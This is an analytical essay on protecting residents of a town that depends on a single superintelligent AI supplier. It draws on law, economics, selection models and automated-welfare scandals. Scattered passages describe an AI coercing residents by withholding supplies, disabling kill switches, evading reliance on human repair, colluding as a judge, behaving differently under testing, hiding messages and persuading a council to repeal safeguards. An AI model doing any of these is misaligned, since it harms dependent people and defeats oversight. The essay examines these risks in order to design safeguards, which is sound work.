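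Without this doctrine, a government that couldn't ban a speech could pay people not to make it. The more people relied on its payments, the more speech it could prevent this way, and a provider of everything could prevent nearly all of it.

But the doctrine has large gaps. In *Wyman v. James* (1971), the Supreme Court let New York end benefits for Barbara James, a mother in the Bronx who had refused to let a caseworker visit her home. The majority reasoned that the visit was not forced, because a mother who refused it would only lose her benefits. The town's AI could use the same argument to defend its cameras.

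A later ruling about land would help the residents more. California would let the Nollan family replace their beach house only if they let the public walk across their beach. In 1987 the Court held that such a condition must serve the same purpose as the permit rule. Under this test the AI could ban sprinklers during a drought but couldn't demand cameras in return for water.

American courts also let governments choose what to fund. A fund for opera doesn't punish rock musicians by turning them down, because they can look for money elsewhere. In the town, the AI is the only supplier, so refusing to supply paper for a critic's pamphlet would silence her, even if the AI called the decision a matter of priorities. A rule for a sole provider would therefore have to be stricter than the American rule.

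For the town, Shue's argument supports a guaranteed minimum, and the doctrine supports a rule against making people give up other rights in exchange for supplies. Reich's argument, taken further than American courts took it, supports an immunity that stops the AI from changing either rule. Each protection works badly without the others. If the AI had to guarantee only the 10 units people need to survive, it could make the other 90 depend on obedience, and few people would refuse to obey. If it were only banned from attaching conditions to supplies, it could cut everyone to 5 units as long as it asked for nothing in return. Without the immunity, it could repeal both rules whenever they became inconvenient.

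### What money can't replace

Some economists would say that people with enough money can buy whatever protection they want. The second fundamental theorem of welfare economics gives this view some support. An outcome is efficient if nobody could be better off without making someone else worse off. There are many such outcomes, some very unequal. According to the theorem, ordinary trade can produce any of them under certain technical conditions if the government first redistributes wealth in the right way. Under those conditions, a government that wanted everyone to live comfortably could redistribute money and leave the rest to markets, without rationing food or fixing its price.

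*Post-AGI Economies* examines whether this still works when some of the traders are superintelligent. One problem is that people may care about non-fungible rights, the paper's term for rights that money can't replace. Suppose a resident would be just as content with cameras in her home if she got 10 extra units a year. That payment would make up for her loss of privacy. Her neighbour wouldn't accept the cameras for any amount, so his right to privacy is non-fungible.

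If the government is aiming for an outcome that includes the neighbour's privacy, and no rule protects that privacy, no combination of prices and payments can bring the outcome about. Payments change which goods he can afford, but they can't make privacy one of his options. By definition, no quantity of goods is an adequate substitute for privacy, so someone has to give him the right to it directly.

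Few rights may be strictly beyond price, since most people would give up a little privacy for a large enough reward. But people can be willing to pay for a right and still be unable to buy it. A resident might gladly pay 30 units a year for an assurance that the AI would never cut her off, but only the AI could sell her this, and it could break its word after she had paid.

Persuasion is a separate problem. The government has to base its payments on what people want at the time. If an AI changes what they want after the money arrives but before they spend it, they will buy different things, and the planned outcome won't occur. The paper concludes that rules against manipulation have to be in place beforehand.

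The new version of the theorem has seven conditions. The last is especially hard to meet because it requires institutions to detect any breach that would change how well off people are, and the paper defines a superintelligent economy as one whose institutions can't keep up with at least one AI. The conditions are necessary only for the standard proof, so markets might still reach a good outcome without meeting them. Even so, the result weakens the case for handing out money and assuming that other protections will follow. That case was never strong for the town, which has no market in essential resources.

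### Income, shares and switches

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank proposals for sharing the wealth that AI creates by how much control people would get over capital, meaning the machines and companies that produce the income. Charity ranks lowest, followed by a cash income from the state. A public wealth fund gives people somewhat more control because the state can vote as a shareholder. Private shares rank higher still because people can cast their own votes and collect dividends even if the company moves abroad. In the highest-ranked arrangement, each person would own some equipment and have a "kill switch" to shut it down.

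The case for moving up the scale is that a cash income relies on a state continuing to pay people whose work it no longer needs. Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too fatalistic, because rich countries already support many people who produce little, and taxpayers help to enforce the system against anyone who cheats. But they add that by the same logic, the owners of robots might support everyone else indefinitely through charity, because each expects the others to. As far as they know, nobody proposes relying on this. The town relies on the charity of a single owner, which is even weaker because there are no other owners to hold it to the custom.

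Alaska's constitution requires the state to put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into a public fund, the Alaska Permanent Fund, which held about 80 billion dollars in 2024, or more than 100,000 dollars for each resident. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend, which was 1,702 dollars in 2024 and 1,000 dollars in 2025. Norway instead uses its fund to help pay for public services.

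Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend money, so each person got $1,022 instead of about $2,050. The state's Supreme Court upheld the veto the next year. Alaskans then elected a governor who promised full dividends, but the legislature has usually paid less than the old formula would give. Alaskans own the fund through their state, but politicians decide each year how much of it they receive.

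AI developers have suggested similar schemes. In his essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed that large American companies give 2.5 percent of their value in shares each year to a fund that would pay every adult. A land tax would also go into the fund. He estimated that within a decade each adult could get about $13,500 a year. In 2024 he suggested giving everyone a share of the computing power that runs a future model, which they could use, sell or donate. In 2025 Anthropic included national funds with stakes in AI among the policies governments might consider if AI disrupted work quickly. The United States already has a small version of private shareholding. Under a 2025 law, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028, and the account must hold funds that track American shares.

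The table applies these ideas to the town. It assumes that the AI runs all the machines, whoever owns them.

| Arrangement | Title | Control | Left per person if the AI refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash income | Residents own the money | The AI, which makes everything the money buys | 5 units |
| Supply in kind | Residents own what has arrived | The AI | 5 units and whatever is in the cupboard |
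| Public wealth fund | The town council | The AI, however the council votes | 5 units |
| Private shares | Residents | The AI | 5 units |
| Personal computing power | Residents | The AI, if it supplies the electricity | 5 units |
| Shares with kill switches | Residents | Residents can stop the machines but not run them | 5 units |
| Works that residents maintain | Residents | Residents | 12 units |

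The arrangements differ more in a market with many AIs. Supply in kind would protect people if food prices rose faster than their income. Shares would give them an income that grew with the economy, if AIs honoured the shares. A large public fund could hire better advisers than a household could, and invest in private companies that don't accept small sums. But an AI would then need to persuade or bribe only one council, instead of 10,000 owners. Where no single seller can cut people off, a diversified source of income is probably the most useful thing they can own.

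If there is only one provider, only the arrangement in the last row changes what people have to eat, though computing power and kill switches could help in other ways. Residents might use their own computers to run a smaller AI that could check the provider's claims and help repair the wells. They would have to supply the power themselves, or the provider could switch the AI off.

Trammell and Ho compare kill switches with strikes, because people could withhold capital as workers withhold labour. If each resident could shut down an equal share of the AI's machines, each switch would control 10,000 units of output a year, a hundred times what that resident receives. But the AI would have good reason to doubt that residents would shut everything down, because strikers need something to live on and at least half of the residents would die if they did it now. The AI might also find and disable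 the switches. The switches are also dangerous, as Trammell and Ho accept, because one angry resident could wreck a pump that her neighbours needed.

### Works that people run themselves

Suppose instead that the residents had kept enough of the old wells, fields and generators to produce 12 units per person, and that repairs, seed and practice required 6 units per person a year. The next table compares this with a fund that raised the town's share of the AI's output from 1 to 2 percent.

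| | Yearly income per person | Left if the AI refuses | Most who could survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The town now | 100 | 5 | 5,000 |
| With the fund | 200 | 5 | 5,000 |
| With maintained works | 94 | 12 | 10,000 |

Unlike the fund, which makes everyone twice as rich but saves nobody, the works could save the whole town. They make everyone slightly poorer and would take 60,000 units a year, or 0.06 percent of what the AI produces.

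A fund could pay for the works. Trammell and Ho point out that people who wanted security could use a cash income to buy voting shares or a family farm, but they give several reasons why people might buy too little of it. Many would trust the next payment to come because it always has. Each buyer would also ignore the benefit to her neighbours, who are safer when control over capital is spread more widely. And some protection, such as policing, is cheaper for a state to provide than for each household to arrange. A shared well is another example, since 10,000 households would waste a great deal by each digging their own. The households would also have to buy the parts in advance, because the AI could refuse to sell them later.

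The works would have to run without anything that only the AI can make. They would also need regular use, so that they didn't decay unnoticed as the old ones did. If the town lived on its own supply for one week a year, it would find out what had broken and who still knew how to fix it.

Even then, 12 units leaves little to spare. If a drought cut the works' expected output by a sixth, there would be only 10 units each. People would also need to share fairly evenly, because a household that took 20 units would leave others short. A resident might still accept cameras rather than live on 12 units, but the AI could no longer get her agreement by threatening her life.

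Stored food and fuel could partly replace working machinery. With their present works, the residents each fall 5 units a year short of what they need to survive, or 50,000 units a year for the whole town. A store of 100,000 units would cover the gap for two years, which might be long enough to repair the wells. The AI makes that much in less than nine hours. But water is bulky and food spoils, so a store works best alongside some land and machinery, to get the residents through the first months.

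These measures would be most useful against an AI that withheld supplies to get its way, lost interest in the town or broke down. They would not protect people from an AI that attacked. An AI that wanted the valley for its own machines could destroy the wells or take the fields, regardless of who legally owned them.

### The price of independence

People are tempted to stop maintaining a backup because the effort is wasted in every year that the AI keeps its side of the arrangement. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model this temptation as a problem of natural selection. In each generation, people either rely on AI or keep the ability to manage without it. Staying independent reduces the number of children they have by a fraction $c$. But the AI systems fail with probability $p$ in each generation, and when they do, only the independent people have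 children.

Let $f$ be the share of a group that stays independent. The group's average growth per generation, on a logarithmic scale, is

$$p\log[f(1-c)] + (1-p)\log(1-cf).$$

The first term covers generations with a failure, and the second covers the rest. Growth is highest when a slightly larger $f$ would gain as much in the first term as it lost in the second:

$$\frac{p}{f} = \frac{(1-p)c}{1-cf}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f = \frac{p}{c}.$$

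If the chance of failure per generation, $p$, is larger than the cost of independence, $c$, the fastest-growing group keeps all its members independent. In Lo and Zhao's example, the cost is 0.3, so with a 12 percent chance of failure per generation, the fastest-growing group keeps 40 percent of its members independent.

This is a poor guide to how much independence people should want, because selection favours the group's growth regardless of what happens to each person in it. When the failure comes, the 60 percent who are not independent leave no descendants, yet the group still grows faster in the long run than one that had protected everybody. The formula also implies that a more reliable AI leaves people more exposed. If failures became ten times rarer, the independent share would fall from 40 percent to 4. Something similar happened in the town, which gave up its wells without anyone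 deciding to.

In the model, independence also determines how well people can restrain AI, because they can penalise AIs that don't serve them only to the extent that they can do without them. With Lo and Zhao's other figures, the independent share must be at least 40 percent for helpful AIs to outgrow unhelpful ones. Suppose developers train a new generation of AI every year, each with a 0.2 percent risk of failure. Over a human generation of 25 years, the total risk is about 5 percent, and selection keeps only 16 percent of people independent. Lo and Zhao conclude that institutions may have to preserve more independence than individuals have reason to keep. They present such results as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

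The number of people worth keeping independent depends as much on the cost of independence as on the risk of losing the supply. The town's works cost each resident 6 percent of their income. Treating this as a cost of 0.06 in the model probably exaggerates it, since people living on 94 units could raise about as many children as people living on 100. Even at that cost, it would be worth keeping everyone independent if the chance of losing the supply were 6 percent or more per generation. If the cost were 0.3, a 6 percent chance would justify keeping only a fifth of them independent.

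Sharing the works makes them cheap, but each household then has a reason not to contribute, because it expects to drink from the well anyway. The independence formula leaves this out by assuming that only those who paid for independence survive. Lo and Zhao find the problem in a related task, checking which AIs benefit people and directing help to those AIs. If everyone shares the benefits equally, people who avoid the work do better than those who do it, and the checking eventually stops. The town could make every household pay towards the works, as many towns do for a fire service.

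The formula also treats failure as an accident whose probability doesn't depend on how well people have prepared. But an AI that wants something from the residents gains less by threatening to refuse them resources if they can survive without its help, so the works should make such a threat less likely as well as less deadly. The model therefore probably undervalues independence as protection against deliberate refusals.

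### Keeping the AI dependent on people

People might also be safer if the AI needed them. In Lo and Zhao's main model, failures sometimes strike all the AIs that share a design, and people help to restore them. If people mostly restore the AIs that have helped them, helpful AIs are more likely to recover, so selection can favour helpfulness even though no AI in the model cares about human welfare.

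When the AIs can't recover from failures without people, they can't drive the human population to zero. If harmful AIs reduce the number of people, fewer are left to repair them, so the next failure hits the AIs harder and people have a chance to recover. This protects the species better than it protects any individual, because many people could die before the AIs declined.

The protection disappears quickly once AIs can repair themselves. Suppose a failure occurs in 2 percent of AI generations, and helping people uses 10 percent of the resources an AI could otherwise put into making more AIs. Selection then favours AIs that don't help people once the AIs' own capacity for repair reaches about a fifth of what people provide, however accurately people reward the helpful ones. AIs can also put resources into repairing themselves, and selection favours this over helping people as soon as it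 gives more protection for the same resources.

Developers could still try to make AIs rely on humans for some essential step, such as making a spare part or entering a restart code. While AIs are weak, this would give people bargaining power without giving up much. A superintelligence would have strong reason to find a way around it, and would probably be able to. The town's AI already does everything for itself, so the residents could no longer make it depend on them, but they could depend less on it by repairing their own wells.

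## What recourse is there against a provider that no one can overpower?

Working wells would keep a family alive if the AI cut them off, but they would be living on 12 units each instead of 100, perhaps because of a clerical error. To get the other 88 back, they would need recourse, meaning something a person can do, with effect, when the provider has wronged them. Recourse has four parts:

1. Notice, in which the provider says what it is about to do and why.
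2. An independent judge, who had no part in the decision.
3. A remedy that somebody actually carries out.
4. The means to live while the dispute runs.

People tend to forget that someone who challenges the provider needs the means to live while waiting for a ruling. A favourable ruling does little for a family that had nothing to eat for the six months before it.

### Waiting for a hearing

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) deals with all four. Twenty New Yorkers on welfare had sued officials who had stopped their payments or were about to. Officials had cut off Juan DeJesus for refusing treatment for drug addiction, although he said he didn't use drugs. *The Constitutional Minimum for the Termination of Welfare Benefits* describes a mother who lost her payments because her landlady wrongly told officials that her husband visited every night. During the four months she waited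 for a hearing, she and her four small children lost their apartment and moved in with her sister, who had nine children. The mother couldn't buy enough food, and her children lost weight and became ill.

New York already provided most of what recourse requires. Officials gave seven days' notice with reasons, and a more senior official would review the file. After the payments stopped, people could have a full hearing before an independent officer, and those who won received everything they had missed. But the process gave them nothing to live on in the meantime. The Court held that stopping aid during a dispute could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits." It added that people who have to spend their days looking for food are badly placed to argue a case.

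The Court required a hearing before any payments stopped, where the recipient could speak in person, question witnesses and bring a lawyer. The person deciding had to give reasons and couldn't be someone who had helped make the original decision.

This order of events also changes who suffers from delay. New York's rules required a hearing within 10 working days of a request and a decision within 12 more, but the state admitted in court that it didn't keep to those limits. When payments continue until the hearing, a delay costs the provider money instead of making the family lose its home, so the provider has a reason to hurry.

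Justice Hugo Black objected that the government would have to go on paying people it owed nothing, and could never recover the money from those who had spent it. His objection was fair for a state with a limited budget, but the AI in the town produces enough to keep supplying everyone who disputes a decision. Supplying four people for a year takes 400 units, or 0.0004 percent of what it produces.

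### Three automated mistakes

The officials in New York made their mistakes one family at a time, but governments have since used software to decide who gets essentials, and a single error has affected thousands of people at once.

| | Robodebt, Australia | Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Home care, Arkansas |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | About 433,000 billed | About 40,000 parents recognised as victims by 2025 | Roughly 8,000 assessed, almost half of whom lost hours |
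| Error | Treated yearly income as if people earned it evenly | Reclaimed a whole year's benefit over small faults | Miscounted some medical conditions |
| Who exposed it | Recipients, journalists and legal aid lawyers | A parents' lawyer, journalists and two members of parliament | Legal aid lawyers |
| Who could stop it | Ministers | Ministers and the highest administrative court | The state agency and the courts |
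| How long it ran | 2015 to 2019 | Mid-2000s to 2019 | 2016 to 2018 |
| Redress | Refunds from 2020, with more compensation agreed in 2025 | Still unfinished in 2025 | A new system in 2019, with claims for damages continuing into the 2020s |

Robodebt compared the income that people on benefits had reported each fortnight with yearly figures from the tax office. Suppose a student earned 13,000 dollars in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. The system would spread her earnings evenly over 26 fortnights, at 500 dollars each, and bill her for hiding income while she was on benefits. She would then have to prove that she had not earned that income, often with payslips from years before.

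Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this method might be unlawful. From 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled several times that averaged income didn't prove a debt. The department didn't appeal, which kept his rulings from public view, and it continued billing everyone else. It stopped in November 2019, when it conceded a court case brought by Deanna Amato, whose tax refund it had taken. By then it had collected about 751 million dollars from 381,000 people. The government repaid the money and in 2020 agreed to 112 million dollars in compensation. In September 2025, ten years after the scheme began, it agreed to pay another 475 million.

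Dutch parents could go to court too, but for years the judges shared the provider's mistake. The tax authority, which paid childcare benefits, read the law as requiring parents who couldn't account for a small part of their childcare costs to repay the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. From 2013, a self-learning program helped choose which claims officials should check, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, advised it to compensate some of the parents, but her superiors ignored her. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, and in December 2024 Palmen became the junior minister in charge of redress.

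In 2016, Arkansas replaced nurses' judgment with an algorithm for deciding how many hours of help a disabled person needed at home. The algorithm cut the help for Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32, and the nurse who assessed her couldn't explain why. Lawyers had to sue to get an explanation. During the case, the algorithm's designer examined the state's version and found that it handled cerebral palsy wrongly. A judge stopped the system in 2018 because the state hadn't given the public proper notice of the new rule.

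These cases are evidence about institutions more than about AI, since the software was simple and officials chose to use it. The flaw in Robodebt's arithmetic was easy to find, yet it took years to stop the scheme because the people who understood the error couldn't end it. In *Freedom in the Digital Age*, Maas (2025) similarly argues that making AI in healthcare and public administration more explainable doesn't free the people it affects if they still can't challenge whoever controls it.

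But all of these schemes did stop. A court, a parliament or a minister could order the provider to change, and the provider had to obey.

### A household with no water

Now suppose the town's AI cuts off a household of four, without meaning them any harm, because its records wrongly show that they have moved away.

The family's neighbours could keep them alive. If the other 9,996 residents replaced the missing 400 units in equal shares, each would give up 0.04 units a year. Even if the same mistake hit nine-tenths of the town, equal sharing would leave everybody with 10 units, just enough to survive. A rule letting people pass on what they receive would therefore be one of the least demanding protections available. But the AI runs the pipes and the power lines, and might treat a hose over the garden fence as a leak or a theft.

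The other parts of recourse are harder to keep. If the AI's reason is "You have moved away", the family can refute it by showing that they still live there. But the AI might instead have cut them off because of a forecast, built from millions of measurements, that supplying their street would endanger the whole network. Nobody in the town could check that forecast. Kolt warns that AIs might also write legal opinions in terms that only other AIs could follow, which would leave people unable to tell what the rule was, let alone whether the AI had broken it.

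The town's judge gets her food and water from the provider she is judging. The American constitution forbids Congress to lower a federal judge's pay while she is in office because, as Alexander Hamilton wrote in 1788, "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will." The town's judge might still rule against the provider, as brave judges have ruled against dictators, but the family couldn't count on her to do so.

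Even a brave judge would have no way to enforce a ruling against the AI. The sanctions that Kolt lists for an AI that breaks the law include confiscating its assets, banning it from some activities, modifying it and destroying it. He notes that people may be unable to impose these once AIs are more capable than they are, and that even a sanction they could impose might not deter a system with very different motives. In the town, a successful sanction might be worse than none, because shutting down the AI to punish it for cutting off one house would cut off all the others.

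### An AI built to obey the law

If nobody can punish the provider for breaking the law, people might build it to obey the law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents should refuse to break a broad set of laws, even when the people they work for order them to. They call agents that would follow any order "AI henchmen". *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) recounts that the law has always assumed a human agent must obey it, whatever her employer wants. An AI has no such duty unless legislators create one and developers build it in.

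Earlier proposals of this kind usually meant translating a few rules into computer code, which works badly for laws that use words like "reasonable". O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current models can read statutes and court decisions directly, with some reliability.

Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) gives several reasons to train an AI to follow the law instead of good moral principles. Elected legislatures make laws, while moral principles would come from whoever trained the AI. The law is also written down in a fairly small set of recognised sources, and courts settle what it means. The case for following the law is strongest for AI working for governments, because officials often have immunity from lawsuits and the public pays any damages. Workshop participants disagreed about how well lawsuits would restrain private companies' AIs, but few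 denied that lawsuits would restrain a government's AIs less than they restrain its human officials.

Whether the law protects anyone then depends on why the AI obeys it. Kolt contrasts two accounts of obedience. Oliver Wendell Holmes, the American judge, asked what the law would look like to a "bad man" who cares only about penalties. H. L. A. Hart, the English legal philosopher, thought that people in a working legal system also use its rules as standards for judging their own conduct. The town's AI faces no penalties, so it would ignore the law if it reasoned like Holmes's bad man. The law would protect people there only if the AI judged its own conduct by the rules, as Hart described.

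If the developers built such an AI and the town had a rule like the one in *Goldberg*, the AI would write to the family before doing anything. The family would reply that they still live there. The AI would keep their water running until the hearing and then do what the judge ordered. The family would therefore have every part of recourse, even though the judge couldn't force the AI to obey.

This substitute for force offers more than any other, but only if many conditions are met. Developers would have to know that the training had worked. Kolt observes that models often recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently, and that a superintelligence might avoid open violations while committing hidden ones. He also notes that Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models don't list obeying the law among their absolute limits.

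The law would also have to be good. If the town did not require hearings, a law-abiding AI could cut the family off tomorrow. Dutch parents suffered for years under a reading of the law that the highest court accepted. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that laws written for people may not cover acts that are harmless when a person does them but destructive at an AI's speed and scale.

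Finally, the residents would have to keep control of the law. Kolt describes the circularity of governing AIs by rules that AIs help draft and interpret. The AI would be the town's best lawyer and most persuasive speaker. It could convince the council to abolish hearings and then follow the new law scrupulously. The residents would still need an immunity that prevented the AI from changing some laws, even by persuading the council.

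### AIs as judges and enforcers

A second AI could be a better judge than any resident. It might understand the forecast about the family's street, and it wouldn't need food. But it would still need electricity, and unless it had its own supply, Alexander Hamilton's warning that "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will" would apply to it too.

Kolt's main concern about AI judges is that most would run on a handful of underlying models and so share the same biases and errors. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10 percent of good complaints. If three judges make their mistakes independently and the majority decides, the chance that a family with a good complaint loses is

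$$3(0.1)^2(0.9) + (0.1)^3 = 0.028,$$

or 2.8 percent. If all three run on the same model and always make the same mistakes, the chance is still 10 percent, and the two extra judges add nothing. It could be much worse if the provider runs on that model too. Whatever led the provider to conclude that the family had moved would probably lead the judges to the same conclusion.

The AI judge might also collude with the provider, because the two would deal with each other for decades and the provider could offer it electricity and computing power. The family has nothing to offer and might come before the judge only once. In Andon Labs' vending-machine tests, some models joined price cartels and others refused, so people can't assume an AI judge would stay honest.

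Residents could make it harder for an AI judge to collude with the provider. They could choose the judge by lot from AIs that different companies had trained on different data, and let it communicate with the provider only in public. They could also test the judge with invented complaints whose right answers they already knew, and replace it if it got too many wrong. These precautions would work best on AIs not much more capable than the people watching them. A superintelligence might recognise the invented complaints, or hide a message to the provider in an ordinary sentence.

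Even if an honest judge rules for the family, someone still has to make the provider open the valve. An AI strong enough to do that could also close the valve itself, so the residents would depend on that AI instead. Adding another AI to restrain it raises the same problem. A group of roughly equal AIs could avoid this, since no single one could defy the rest, but the family would be safe only while most of the group cared whether they had water.

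### Separate AIs for water, food and power

The residents could also divide the supply among several AIs, so that no single AI controls everything they need. In the family's case, only the AI that runs the water would treat the house as empty. The family would still have food and light, and they could carry water from next door while they complained.

That works only if the AIs don't share information. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures can become correlated when institutions rely on the same models, infrastructure or decision systems. If all three AIs consult one register of addresses, they will all cut the family off on the same day.

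Dividing the supply by type also gives the residents more ways to lose something they can't do without. If each AI has a 1 percent chance of stopping in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one stops is

$$1 - 0.99^3 \approx 0.03,$$

about three times the risk with a single provider. People can't drink electricity, so two working AIs are little help when the water stops for good.

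Three providers could also demand more in total than one would. The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot showed in 1838 that when people must use several goods together, separate monopolists charge more for them in total than a single monopolist would, because each ignores the sales the others lose when it raises its price. If the three AIs wanted something from the residents, such as cameras or land, each might make its own demands without regard to what the others were already taking.

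However, the AIs would need one another, which could give the family some recourse. The water AI needs power for its pumps, and the power AI needs water for cooling. If the water AI wrongly cut off the family, the power AI could threaten to stop the pumps until the water AI put things right. But carrying out the threat would leave the whole town without water, so the power AI would need a way to punish the water AI without harming its customers.

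Three AIs that could each supply all the essentials would be better. If each had the same 1 percent chance of stopping in a given year, and their failures were independent, all three would fail in the same year only once in a million years on average. If one stopped, the family could ask another for water. Being able to move to a rival protects the family only if at least one rival would serve them.

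### A provider that ties its own hands

The provider might limit its own power. Rulers have sometimes done this because their subjects wouldn't trust them otherwise. Economists call the problem one of credible commitment. A promise is credible only if its maker will still want to keep it, or have to, when the time comes.

The best-known example comes from Douglass North and Barry Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). England's Stuart kings had forced rich subjects to lend them money, dismissed judges who displeased them and, in 1672, suspended repayment of much of what they owed. This made lenders cautious. After the revolution of 1688, the monarch could no longer raise taxes or set aside laws without Parliament, and judges later gained security in their posts. Many lenders also had allies in Parliament who would resist a default. Because the Crown had lost the power to cheat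 its lenders, people were now willing to lend, and government debt rose from about 1 million pounds in 1688 to nearly 17 million in 1697.

Later historians have questioned how quickly this worked. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that the government's interest rates stayed high and unstable for decades after 1688. Even on North and Weingast's account, the king didn't make the promise credible by himself. Parliament controlled the money he needed for a war with France, and the English had already removed two kings in 40 years.

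Thompson's idea that a superintelligence might fix its own tax rate follows the same reasoning. He adds that it could promise to follow a fair procedure before taking anything.

Suppose the residents mine 50 tonnes of zinc a year when they expect the AI to take whatever it likes, and it takes 40. If they trusted it to take only half, they would mine 100, and it would get 50. Let $T$ be what the AI gets each year without the limit, $T'$ what it gets with the limit, and $c$ the yearly cost of binding itself. It gains from the limit if

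$$T' - T > c.$$

In this example, the AI gains as long as it loses less than 10 tonnes a year by binding itself. It would also have good reason to correct its mistake about the family, because miners who saw a household lose its water without a hearing would wonder whether they could lose theirs too.

The town's AI does all its own work and wants nothing the residents produce, so $T$ and $T'$ are both zero. It therefore gains nothing from the limit, however little it gives up by accepting it. It also has no Parliament to make it keep its promises. It might still promise hearings, and it might keep that promise for as long as it runs, but only because it is kind or has been trained to respect the law. The family would still be relying on its character, as they were before the promise.

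An AI that did care about the residents could make a more convincing commitment than a promise about hearings, which the family couldn't verify, by handing over stores of food and water in advance. The family could then count the water barrels in their cellar. The AI would have good reason to hand over the stores, because even a kind AI makes mistakes and can't be sure that later versions of itself will be as kind.
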